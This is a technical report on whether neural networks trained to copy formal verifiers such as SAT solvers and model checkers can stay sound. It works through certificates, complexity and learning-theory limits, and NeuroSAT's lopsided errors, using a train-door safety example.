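# Can neural networks trained to imitate formal verifiers keep their soundness?

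## What soundness means and how a verifier is copied into a network

A formal verifier is a program that uses logic or exhaustive search to decide whether a system meets a stated property. The system may be a chip, another program, a security protocol or a train door controller, and the property is often that some bad event can never happen. A "safe" verdict from a formal verifier covers every possible case, while testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

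Full coverage can be very slow because the number of states a system can be in tends to multiply with every component. A check that takes seconds on a small design may never finish on a larger one. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks on the output of formal verifiers, hoping to get the same verdicts in milliseconds. A network that replaces the verifier in this way is called a learned surrogate. It is clearly faster, but it is much less certain that its "safe" verdict means the same thing as the verifier's, and the answer depends on some definitions.

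### What the verifiers take in and give out

A SAT solver takes in a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable (SAT) if some assignment of true and false makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does. The SAT Competition is the main contest for solvers, and its *Output Format* allows three answers: SATISFIABLE, with the assignment attached where the track asks for it; UNSATISFIABLE, which in the main track needs a proof written to a file; and UNKNOWN.

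To check safety with such a solver, an engineer encodes the question "can the bad event happen?" as a formula. SAT means that a violation exists, and the assignment describes it. UNSAT means that no violation exists, so the system is safe.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks into a few operations. The solver picks a variable and tries a value for it. It then works out every value this choice forces through unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last must be true. If the forced values contradict each other, the solver derives a new clause that records the reason, jumps back and tries again. A contradiction that arises with no choices in place proves the formula UNSAT.

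A model checker takes in a system, described as states and the transitions between them, and a specification, and answers yes or no to whether the system meets the specification. The specification is usually a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, such as "the door stays locked until the train has stopped". *OCTAL* (Mukherjee, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical method for one such language, linear temporal logic. The checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours that break the specification, combines it with the system, and looks for any behaviour that both permit. If there is none, the system meets the specification. The combined automaton can be as large as the system multiplied by two to the power of the specification's length, and this growth is what makes checking slow. When the answer is no, a model checker can return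 a counterexample. For hardware, *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes this as a sequence of time frames from an initial state to a bad one, with the value of every state variable and input at each step.

A theorem prover takes a statement in a formal logic, along with a proof or instructions for finding one, and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. Lean, a prover for both mathematics and software, separates finding a proof from checking it. Programs called tactics search for a proof and write it out, and a minimal kernel only checks the result. A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the statement is true or false. A bug in a tactic can cause such a failure, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

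### Two errors of unequal weight

The term "soundness" comes from mathematical logic. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik and colleagues) recalls that a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. Similarly, a formal verifier is sound if every "safe" verdict it gives is true, on every input, and this is the requirement that protects passengers. A verifier is complete if it eventually recognises every safe system as safe. Some definitions are stricter. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to return only genuine counterexamples, and a complete one to reach a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

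A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false "safe" verdict calls an unsafe system safe, and a single one breaks soundness. A false alarm calls a safe system unsafe. Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, points out that whether an error is a false alarm or breaks soundness depends on what counts as a violation. If an analysis wrongly reports reachable code as dead, the error is a false alarm in a style checker, but it is unsound in an optimising compiler, which will delete code that the program needs. A safety check avoids this ambiguity because the violation is always an unsafe system.

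An engineer who investigates a false alarm loses a few hours finding that the reported problem cannot occur. But nobody investigates a false "safe" verdict, so the system goes into service with the flaw.

Soundness alone, however, is easy to achieve. As Meyer notes, an analyser that rejects everything is sound but useless, and in practice people soon stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A useful verifier must be sound and still pass most safe systems. This matters for learned surrogates because a network normally outputs a score, and its operator can reduce false "safe" verdicts by requiring a higher score, at the expense of more false alarms. Without some further argument about the network, the only threshold that guarantees soundness is one that rejects every system.

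"The rate of wrong safe verdicts" can mean two quite different numbers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 designs are unsafe, and a surrogate passes every safe design and 10 of the unsafe ones. Its false-safe rate, the share of unsafe designs that it calls safe, is 10%. But only 10 of its 9,910 "safe" verdicts are wrong, or about 0.1%, and its overall accuracy is 99.9%. If half the designs were unsafe and the false-safe rate stayed at 10%, 500 of its 5,500 "safe" verdicts would be wrong, or about 9%, though the network had not changed. Even Meyer's careful article switches between the two measures. It first measures unsoundness with a formula from classification theory that gives the false-safe rate when applied to a search for violations, and later divides the missed violations by everything the analysis passed.

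For a sound verifier both numbers are zero, on all possible inputs and not just on a sample.

### A train door in four clauses

Suppose a train door obeys two rules: if the train is moving, the door is locked; if the door is locked, it is not open. Can the train be moving with the door open? Write m for moving, l for locked and o for open. The two rules and the feared situation become four clauses:

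1. (not m or l)
2. (not l or not o)
3. (m)
4. (o)

Clauses 3 and 4 require m and o to be true, so only l remains to choose. Clause 1 fails if l is false, and clause 2 fails if l is true. No assignment satisfies every clause, so the formula is UNSAT and the door is safe.

If a wiring or software error changes "not o" to "o" in the second clause, the rule becomes (not l or o), which means that a locked door is open. Setting m, l and o to true then satisfies all four clauses, so the formula is SAT. This assignment describes a train running with its door open, so the verdict is "unsafe".

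The formula has six literals, and only one of them changed. The two versions have the same variables, the same number of clauses and the same clause lengths, so almost any summary statistic would be nearly the same for both, but their verdicts are opposite. An exact solver can still tell them apart because it follows the consequences of each literal. A neural network learns from regularities across many examples, so it has difficulty with formulas that look nearly alike but need opposite answers.

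### Certificates and checkers

A certificate is an object that lets a simple program, called the checker, confirm a verdict without repeating the work that produced it. For a SAT verdict, the satisfying assignment can serve as the certificate, because the checker can substitute its values and test whether every clause is true. An UNSAT verdict is harder to certify because it means that no satisfying assignment exists, and Philipp (2026) stresses in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that the verdict alone offers nothing to inspect.

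The remedy is to make the solver write a proof. In the LRAT format, which Philipp explains, each step adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order in which to use them. The proof for the door needs only one step, which adds the empty clause, which nothing can make true, with the hint "3, 4, 1, 2". The checker follows the hint in order. Clause 3 forces m, clause 4 forces o, and clause 1 then forces l. These values make clause 2 false, which is a contradiction, so the formula is UNSAT. If the checker is given the same hint for the altered door, it reaches clause 2, finds it true instead of false, and rejects the proof. Because the checker does no searching, it can be small enough for people to prove it correct.

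A checker may also reject a valid certificate. According to Philipp, this reduces coverage but never soundness.

Model checkers can supply certificates too. The usual certificate for a "safe" verdict is an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every transition and excludes the bad states. For the train, it might be "whenever the train moves, the door is locked and shut". *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) uses a circuit containing such an invariant as the certificate and confirms the invariant with three calls to a SAT solver.

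In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) replace the fixed certificate with an interactive check, in which the checking program sends the model checker randomly chosen questions about its run. In their experiments, the probability that a false claim passes never exceeded about one in four million. This probability comes from the checking program's random choices, so the bound holds for each system separately, even one that an adversary has picked. A network's test accuracy is an average over systems, so it gives no bound for the particular system an engineer is verifying.

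Certificates exist partly because exact tools have bugs. An algorithm may be sound while the program that implements it is not. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* dates the requirement for proofs in the UNSAT tracks to 2013, and *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) attributes it to the general unreliability of solvers' negative answers. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, one wrong answer or one wrong certificate disqualifies a solver. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which the program verifier Verus depends on. A learned surrogate should therefore be compared with exact tools that have bugs. But when an exact tool gives a wrong verdict, someone can locate and repair the defect, and a certificate can expose the error immediately, whereas a network's bare verdict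 comes with nothing to check.

According to Lean's manual, relying on a checked proof still requires trusting the soundness of the logic, the kernel's code, and the match between the formal statement and what its author meant. If the engineer has written the wrong rule for the door, no verifier can detect the mistake.

### How a network learns from a verifier

The method for building a surrogate has changed little since Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) used it to train the network NeuroSAT in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. Researchers generate many instances, either randomly or from existing benchmarks, then run the exact tool on each and record its verdict as the label. They train a network to predict the label from the instance and measure its accuracy on instances held out from training. Many of these networks are graph neural networks, which read a problem as a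 graph and repeatedly pass messages between connected nodes.

Each stage affects soundness. The choice of instances determines what the network can learn. Selsam and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a collection of formulas in which crude statistics are enough to predict satisfiability, so a network could score perfectly without learning anything useful for other formulas. They guarded against this by training on pairs of nearly identical formulas. Their generator adds random clauses until the exact solver, MiniSat, finds the formula unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable twin. In their main training problems, the twins differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

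An instance can be labelled only if the exact tool finishes on it, so the training set is limited to instances that the tool solves reasonably quickly. The surrogate, however, is most useful on instances where the exact tool is slow. This makes distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training and the cases met later, almost inevitable.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty averaged over the examples. Selsam et al. and Mukherjee et al. both use cross-entropy, which in its ordinary form penalizes a false "safe" verdict as much as an equally confident false alarm. A designer can make one kind of error rarer by weighting it more heavily, but the average penalty can be very low even if a few cases are disastrous.

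The held-out test estimates how often the network errs on instances from the same source. Mukherjee and colleagues balanced their training and validation data equally between systems that meet the specification and systems that do not, which is sensible for learning but may not match the mix found in practice. Even a perfect score on ten thousand held-out formulas would not establish soundness, because soundness is a claim about all formulas.

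A network can also learn from the verifier's steps instead of its verdicts, which provides a training example at every decision rather than one bit per instance. Zhang and colleagues take the full record of a MiniSat run and delete each decision that the solver later undid. Replaying the remaining decisions on the same formula needs only about 4% of the original propagations, and propagation takes up nearly 90% of MiniSat's running time. Their network, ImitSAT, predicts the next decision from the formula and the decisions so far.

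### What job the network does

Soundness depends on the network's job once it is in use, even if the network was trained on the verifier's reasoning steps and not just its verdicts. The literature usually distinguishes two arrangements. *G4SATBench* (2023) separates standalone neural solvers from networks that guide a conventional solver, and *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) makes much the same distinction. The standalone group includes both networks that only give a verdict and networks that produce a satisfying assignment. Because anyone can check the assignment, these count as separate jobs here, which makes three in total.

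A network may give the verdict itself. The engineer feeds in the door, the network returns "safe", and no exact method checks the answer, so an unsafe door can get a false "safe" verdict. Of the three jobs, only this one puts soundness at risk, and a network that does it is a learned surrogate in the strict sense.

A network may instead guide an exact solver's search. ImitSAT proposes which variable to try next and which value to give it, leaving the rest of the solver unchanged. A poor proposal wastes time on a fruitless branch but cannot produce a false UNSAT, because the solver still reports UNSAT only after deriving a contradiction from the clauses. Zhang and colleagues limit the wasted time by capping the number of queries to the network and returning to the solver's ordinary rule when the network is uncertain.

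A network may instead propose a certificate for a checker to confirm. Suppose it suggests the hint "3, 4, 1, 2" for the door. If the hint is right, the checker accepts it, and it doesn't matter that a network suggested it. If the hint is wrong, the checker rejects it and the engineer still has no verdict. The certificate must also match the verdict. A satisfying assignment, which Selsam and colleagues could often read out of their network's internal values, proves that a violation exists. To support a verdict of "safe", the network must produce a proof or an invariant, because failing to find a violation doesn't prove that there is none.

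Mukherjee and colleagues suggest running an exact model checker on a limited set of candidates selected by their network, which they do not intend as a replacement for exact checkers. This preserves soundness if the exact checker re-examines every system that the network labeled safe, because every final "safe" verdict then comes from the exact checker. If it examines only the systems that the network flagged as suspicious, all the others go into service based only on the network's verdict.

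## What complexity theory and learning theory allow

SAT is NP-complete, and the theorems rule out a network that is fast, sound and complete on formulas of every size. A designer who gives up one of those properties may be able to keep the other two. The limits on training are more awkward.

### What the hardness results rule out

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. It is also NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time translation turns any problem in NP into a SAT formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore solve everything in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

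A trained network is an algorithm, so complexity theory applies to it. A graph neural network that passes messages for a fixed number of rounds, using numbers of ordinary precision, runs in time roughly proportional to the formula's size. If one such network could correctly decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, P would equal NP.

Training a separate, larger network for each input size would probably not get around this. The class P/poly contains the problems that a family of circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length and a polynomial limit on how fast the circuits grow. The definition ignores the work of finding the circuits, so it covers even networks with unlimited training. If polynomial-size networks were correct at every length, NP would lie inside P/poly, and Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.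 The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate "there is" and "for all". In SAT, the question is whether there is an assignment that works. One level up, it is whether there is a choice that works against every reply. Few theorists expect a collapse, which would mean that every question with a longer chain could be rewritten with one "there is" followed by one "for all".

Both results concern all input sizes at once, so neither rules out a network that is correct up to a fixed size. A formula with 20 variables has about a million possible assignments, and an engineer could build a network that tries them all. With 100 variables there are about 10^30, too many for this design but perhaps not for a more efficient one. Researchers have constructed a transformer that decides 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals per clause, up to a chosen size. Nobody can work out from P ≠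 NP alone the size at which a particular network must start to fail.

The results also allow a fast check that is sound at every size. A program that never answers "safe" is one example, but a more useful one runs only unit propagation, the step in which a SAT solver works out forced values, and answers "safe" if it reaches a contradiction without guessing. It takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length, and every "safe" verdict it gives is correct. It answers "safe" for the train door, where the contradiction follows from forced values alone. It raises a false alarm on the formula (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b), which is also unsatisfiable, because no clause forces a value until a or b is guessed.

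If P ≠ NP, no check for an NP-hard problem can be fast, sound and complete on every input, but its designer can choose which property to give up. Exact solvers give up speed on some inputs, and unit propagation gives up completeness. A network trained on verdicts usually gives up soundness, although complexity theory does not require it to. Theorem provers face a stricter limit, because no program, however slow, halts with the right answer on every statement of first-order logic.

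### Whether the conjectures are still open

These arguments depend on conjectures, and in 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis but not P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 3 December 2026, the theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect AI to settle it soon.

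Two conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP also matter here: that NP is not contained in P/poly, and that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. For SAT, the second conjecture means that no proof format gives every unsatisfiable formula a proof of polynomial length. Both conjectures are unproven, since either would imply P ≠ NP, which is itself unproven.

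Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof that Anthropic released in November. The proof establishes the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, but leaves P ≠ NP itself open. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP. Hardness arguments that rely on it no longer work, but this report uses none of them. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning.

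*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and that the theorist Scott Aaronson now feels a proof is not far off. It adds that a proof of P = NP need not supply a method fast enough to use. A SAT algorithm with a running time of n^100 would prove P = NP but would be too slow to verify practical systems such as train doors.

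### Cheap training data come from an easier problem

Even a surrogate that is allowed some errors needs labelled examples, often millions of them, and producing them is itself computationally hard. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, study generators, programs that use random bits to produce an instance together with its correct label. They prove that no polynomial-time generator can have a nonzero chance of producing each instance of an NP-hard problem unless NP = coNP, and that the instances such a generator does produce make up an easier problem than the original.

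The proof uses the generator's random bits as a certificate. If the generator outputs a formula labelled UNSAT, anyone who has the bits it used can rerun it, get the same formula and label, and conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable. The certificate is short because a polynomial-time program can read only polynomially many bits. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, every such formula would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP.

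By the same reasoning, every instance the generator does produce has a short certificate for its label, whether SAT or UNSAT. Classifying the generator's output is therefore in both NP and coNP, and no problem in both classes is NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

The easier problem can still be hard. Factoring large numbers, on which much encryption depends, also belongs to both classes, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for it on ordinary computers. But the generated problem can also be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues construct an example from a set of strings that any polynomial-time process almost never produces. The "yes" instances of their problem are a 1 followed by a string outside the set, or a 0 followed by a string inside it. Since generated strings are nearly always outside the set, the label can nearly always be read from the first bit, and a network that reads only that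 bit will score almost perfectly. The problem is artificial, but they suspect that many natural problems behave similarly to a lesser degree.

Their experiment uses a natural one, conjunctive query containment. A database query returns everything that meets a list of conditions, and query p is contained in query q if, on every possible database, each result of p is also a result of q. Deciding containment is NP-complete. Yehuda and colleagues drew random pairs of queries from a distribution in which containment holds about half the time and both classes have the same structure, then labelled them with Vampire, an exact theorem prover. Vampire was too slow to label the millions of pairs they wanted, so they made 99 more from each labelled pair, using random rewrites that cannot change the label. For example, merging two variables in p makes p stricter, so if q contained p before, it still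 does.

They trained five recurrent networks on 15 million pairs each. The networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 unseen pairs made the same way from new seeds. They were then tested on two sets labelled entirely by an exact solver. The first was all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Accuracy was lower on this set, although always answering "not contained" would have scored above 90%. It was lower still on the second set, 250,000 balanced pairs with ten conditions in p and eight in q. Length may explain some of the second drop, because the paper gives the longest p in training as ten conditions in one place and eight in another. Length cannot explain the first drop, since two-condition queries are at the small end of the training range.

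Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the generation method. They do not identify it, but their list of rewrites suggests a candidate. When q contains p, the rewrites add conditions to p and remove them from q, and they merge variables in p and split them in q. When q does not contain p, they add conditions to q, merge variables in q and split them in p. Yehuda and colleagues had given both classes the same structure in the seed pairs, but the rewrites undid this. After a long chain of rewrites, a network could classify many pairs correctly just by counting conditions and variables.

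The theorem covers only generators that run in polynomial time, which excludes researchers who label every training formula with an exact solver and accept being limited to small formulas. Yehuda and colleagues cite NeuroSAT as a case of data made by rewriting, but Selsam and colleagues ran MiniSat on the formulas they built, so the theorem does not apply to their data. Yehuda and colleagues also say that a network might learn an NP-hard problem if given a large enough training set with accurate labels. Their "Catch-22" is that exact labels take too much computation at scale, while labels that can be produced quickly come from an easier problem.

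For SAT, the formulas that no efficient generator can fully cover are the unsatisfiable ones. A generator can efficiently produce satisfiable formulas by choosing an assignment and adding random clauses that the assignment satisfies, and every satisfiable formula has some chance of appearing. In safety terms, an efficient generator can produce every unsafe system but not every safe one, so a surrogate's errors on the missing systems would be false alarms. False alarms do not violate soundness, but a network that has learned patterns that the generator introduced may also pass an unsafe system because it resembles the generator's safe ones. A test set from the same generator is unlikely to reveal this.

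### What message passing can imitate

Even with perfect labels, a network's architecture may be unable to do what a solver does. Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argue this for graph neural networks. The networks they consider have a node for each literal and each clause, and connect every clause to the literals in it. In each round, a literal's node updates its vector using its previous vector, its negation's vector, and the vectors of the clauses that contain it. Clause nodes update from their literals in the same way. The update rule and the graph stay the same in every round.

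Exact solvers change the formula as they run. After choosing a value, they drop the clauses it satisfies and shorten others, and conflict-driven solvers also add new clauses. Chen and Yang argue that message passing on a fixed graph cannot imitate these changes. They show that it can imitate WalkSAT, a local search that starts from a random assignment, picks an unsatisfied clause, flips one of its variables, and repeats until the assignment satisfies every clause. WalkSAT can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists, so if a network works like WalkSAT, its "safe" verdict means only that its search found no violation.

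Chen and Yang offer the wider claim as a conjecture, and say it remains open whether such networks can establish unsatisfiability. Their argument covers less than it first appears to, because a network can ignore a clause without deleting it from the graph, by marking the clause's vector as satisfied. Their construction for WalkSAT relies on marks of this kind. These marks let message passing on a fixed graph perform unit propagation, which is enough to prove the train door safe. Given enough rounds and some way to choose the next variable, it could also imitate plain backtracking search, which needs to store little beyond its current guesses. Learned clauses are a more serious obstacle, because a solver may record far more of them than a fixed set of nodes can hold. Time is also an obstacle, because some searches take exponentially many steps and a network with a fixed number of rounds stops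 long before they end.

A firmer limit is that symmetry can make a satisfiable formula indistinguishable from an unsatisfiable one to a message-passing network. For example, six variables in a ring can be required to differ from their neighbours, using two clauses per pair, (a or b) and (not a or not b). Alternating true and false around the ring satisfies this formula. If the six variables form two separate triangles instead, the formula is unsatisfiable, because at least two corners of each triangle must have the same value. Both formulas have twelve clauses, and every variable in both has two neighbours. If all the variables start alike, message passing computes the same vectors for both formulas, so the network must return the same verdict. Since the ring formula is satisfiable, the network can be sound only if it calls both formulas unsafe.

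The standard measure of this limit is the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which has a hierarchy of stronger versions that compare larger groups of nodes. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, prove that even the full hierarchy cannot, in general, distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas. In their experiments, random formulas from the G4SAT benchmark were largely distinguishable, but industrial formulas from the SAT Competition often required more expressive power to predict a satisfying assignment. A high score on random formulas is therefore weak evidence of performance on industrial ones. Random starting values, which Chen and Yang use in their WalkSAT construction, break the symmetry, but the verdict may differ between runs.

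### What a PAC guarantee covers

Learning theory covers how much data is needed to learn a reliable rule. Its usual guarantee is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The guarantee holds for an error rate ε and a failure probability δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of training examples, the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution.

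For a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, the calculation is short. A rule with an error rate of ε or more gets through m independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. This is below δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so about 1.1 billion examples are enough for an error rate of 1%. This assumes that some setting is perfect and that training finds one that makes no mistakes on the examples. Networks often need far fewer examples in practice. But under this bound, cutting the error rate by a factor of a thousand takes about a thousand times as many examples, and no finite number guarantees an error rate of zero.

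Like overall accuracy, ε counts both kinds of error together, so a network can achieve a small ε and still fail completely at soundness. If 1% of designs are unsafe, for example, a network that calls every design safe meets the standard for ε = 1%. The guarantee also stops applying when the designs come from a different source, as do the confidence bounds that researchers compute from held-out tests.

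### Learned verifiers for chains of reasoning

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) look for stronger guarantees in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifiers check chains of reasoning, such as the step-by-step solutions that language models write in ordinary language, which formal verifiers cannot read. The verifier judges each step using the problem and the earlier steps, and either accepts the chain or reports the first faulty step. The learner tries to match a perfect verifier, so the mathematics also applies to a network trained to copy a formal tool's judgements about steps.

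In the simplest version, problems and chains come from one distribution and the bound above applies. Balcan and colleagues explain that this is too weak because the natural response to a rejected step is to replace it and try again until the verifier accepts. The revised chains no longer come from the training distribution, because the verifier's own feedback has changed them.

They therefore propose what they call a trustable verifier. On most problems from a given distribution, it must accept the correct chains and reject every faulty one, no matter how the faulty one arose. A learner can achieve this with roughly as many training problems as the simple version needs, on four conditions:

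- New problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.
- The candidate set contains a perfect verifier.
- The number of possible reasoning steps is finite.
- Each problem has only a few correct chains, and the learner sees all of them for every training problem.

The last condition matters most, because a learner that knows every correct chain can list every way of departing from one in a single step and train on each departure as a known error. Any faulty chain must depart from the correct ones somewhere, so a verifier that catches every first departure catches every faulty chain. Balcan and colleagues suggest that a SAT solver with a fixed rule for choosing variables would meet this condition, because it produces one chain per formula. The resulting verifier would reject any valid argument that differed from the solver's, so soundness here means agreement with a reference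 reasoner. Balcan and colleagues warn against confusing it with soundness in formal logic, because they study reasoning in natural language, while formal logic deals with proofs in a precise formal language.

A problem often has many correct chains, and the learner sees only one of them, picked at random. For this case, Balcan and colleagues use a unanimity rule that keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training chains, and accepts a new chain only if all of those candidates do. The perfect verifier is always kept, so the rule rejects every faulty chain on all problems, not just on most. Of the learning theory guarantees described here, this one is closest to a formal verifier's. The soundness comes entirely from the assumption that the candidate set contains a perfect verifier. With no examples, the rule would be just as sound, though it might accept hardly anything. Examples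 only eliminate candidates that reject correct chains.

The rule also needs very many examples, because the number grows with |H| itself and not with its logarithm. For a million candidates, the figure is a million, compared with about 14 for the simple version, before either is scaled up for the error rate. For the network with a million 16-bit weights, it is a number with nearly five million digits. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this in general. In their construction, the chains fall into |H| groups, one of which is faulty, and a correct example rules out only its own group as the faulty one. With too few examples, a verifier that accepts even half of the correct chains must accept chains from groups missing from its training examples, and one of those groups may be the faulty one. Sets of candidates with more structure can need far fewer examples. If each candidate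 is defined by which of n axioms it allows, there are 2^n candidates, but a number of examples proportional to n is enough.

Nobody can apply the unanimity rule directly to neural networks, because it requires checking the output of every setting of the weights that fits the data. Checking whether a handful of trained networks agree is feasible, but they may all make the same mistake.

### The price of perfect soundness

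*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) assumes no distribution over chains. They can arrive in any order, including one that an adversary picks, and the learner sees the right answer after each verdict. The paper counts the learner's total mistakes, which are either soundness mistakes (accepting a faulty step) or completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct one).

If soundness mistakes and false alarms count equally, a learner choosing among a million candidate verifiers makes at most about 20 mistakes. If it may never make a soundness mistake, an adversary can force it into 999,999 false alarms. The general bound in *Verify to Amplify* is 1,413 total mistakes when one of them may be a soundness mistake, and 181 when two may be. For the particular set of verifiers that lets the adversary force 999,999 false alarms, allowing one soundness mistake reduces the total to one mistake.

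This trade suits a system that writes and checks its own reasoning. A generator that gets each of 20 steps right half the time produces a fully correct chain about once in a million attempts. If a reliable verifier checks each step, the generator can retry rejected steps and succeed on most problems, and a false alarm only adds one more try. But if the verifier checks train doors, its one permitted mistake may put an unsafe door into service. The learner also needs the right answer after every verdict, so somebody has to run the exact verifier while it is learning.

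Balcan and colleagues also identify a risk in training a network on a verifier's past output. They compare a learner that studies records of a reasoner working with the expert verifier to one that does the verifying itself during training and receives corrections. For the same number of examples, learning from records can raise the rate of soundness errors by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the candidate verifiers can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. The increase happens when the learned verifier rejects a correct step, which the expert would never have done. Such an error normally only wastes time, but here it leads the reasoner to try something that does not appear in the records and contains a faulty step, which the learned verifier accepts. The proof uses a reasoner designed to behave this way, so the factor is a worst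 case.

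## Networks trained on SAT solvers' verdicts

SAT is a convenient test of whether a network can copy a verifier, because random formulas take almost no computation to generate and exact solvers label the small ones in milliseconds. Researchers have trained networks on those labels for most of a decade. The networks have become fairly good at finding violations, but there is little evidence that any of them can establish that none exists.

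### How NeuroSAT reads a formula

NeuroSAT, which Selsam and colleagues published in 2018, reads a formula as the graph described earlier, with a node for each literal and each clause. One kind of edge joins each clause to its literals, and another joins each literal to its negation. The train door's formula becomes a graph with six literal nodes, four clause nodes, six edges between clauses and literals, and three edges between literals and their negations.

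Every node holds a vector of 128 numbers. All the literals start with one shared vector and all the clauses with another. Each round of message passing then makes two updates:

1. Every literal sends a message to the clauses that contain it. Each clause adds up its messages and computes a new vector from the total and its memory of earlier rounds.
2. Every clause sends a message back to its literals. Each literal adds up its messages and computes a new vector from the total, its memory, and the current vector of its negation.

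After 26 rounds, a small network converts each literal's vector into a number called its vote. The verdict is SAT if the average vote is positive and UNSAT if it is negative.

NeuroSAT applies the same learned functions to every node in every round, so once trained it can process a formula of any size and run for any number of rounds. Renaming the variables, reordering the clauses, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula can't change its verdict, because the graph stays the same.

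Selsam and colleagues trained the network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and the only label for each was whether MiniSat had found it satisfiable. The formulas came in the twin pairs described earlier, in which the two formulas differ in one literal. A 40-variable formula has almost 200 clauses, and MiniSat needs over a hundred propagations to solve it. Selsam and colleagues also tried a recurrent network that read each formula as a sequence instead of a graph, but it did no better than guessing, even on its training set.

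### What 85% accuracy means for safety

On new formulas with exactly 40 variables, NeuroSAT gave the right verdict 85% of the time. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

Suppose an engineer uses it to check 1,000 designs of which half are unsafe, and each design becomes a formula like those in the test. UNSAT means safe, so the results would be:

| | Called safe (UNSAT) | Called unsafe (SAT) |
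|---|---|---|
| 500 safe designs | 480 | 20 |
| 500 unsafe designs | 135 | 365 |

The network classifies 615 designs as safe, but 135 of them (22%) are unsafe. It misclassifies 27% of the unsafe designs and only 4% of the safe ones. Classifying an unsafe design as safe breaks soundness, and 135 of the network's 155 errors are of this kind.

If 1% of the designs were unsafe, the 22% would fall to about 0.3%, and if 90% were, it would rise to 72%. The false-safe rate would stay at 27%.

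### "UNSAT" means "no solution found yet"

The votes show why the errors are so lopsided. On a typical satisfiable formula, almost every literal votes weakly for UNSAT during the early rounds. A few scattered literals then start voting for SAT. After that, nearly all the literals suddenly switch to SAT with high confidence, and the votes stop changing.

The literals' vectors have by then separated into two clusters. Making the literals in one cluster true and those in the other false often satisfies the formula. Selsam and colleagues tried both assignments for each formula and recovered a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable ones, almost as many as the 73% that the network called SAT. They concluded that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and guesses SAT only once it has found one.

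On an unsatisfiable formula the switch never happens, and the votes remain weakly UNSAT for as long as the network runs. The same happens on the satisfiable formulas that the network gets wrong. The network therefore gives much the same output for a safe design as for an unsafe one whose flaw it has missed. The usual remedy of requiring a higher score before accepting a "safe" verdict does not work either, because NeuroSAT is never highly confident that a formula is UNSAT. A strict threshold would reject almost every safe design along with the unsafe ones.

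NeuroSAT's one-sided search comes partly from its training task. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture to predict, for each literal, whether any satisfying assignment includes it. That network made both false positives and false negatives, showed no sudden switch, and gave reasonable answers within a few rounds.

### Larger formulas and different problems

NeuroSAT can solve formulas much larger than any in its training set if it runs for longer. A 200-variable formula has 2^160 times as many possible assignments as the largest training formula. The network solved under 10% of the satisfiable formulas of this size within the usual 26 rounds, and 25% with four times as many rounds.

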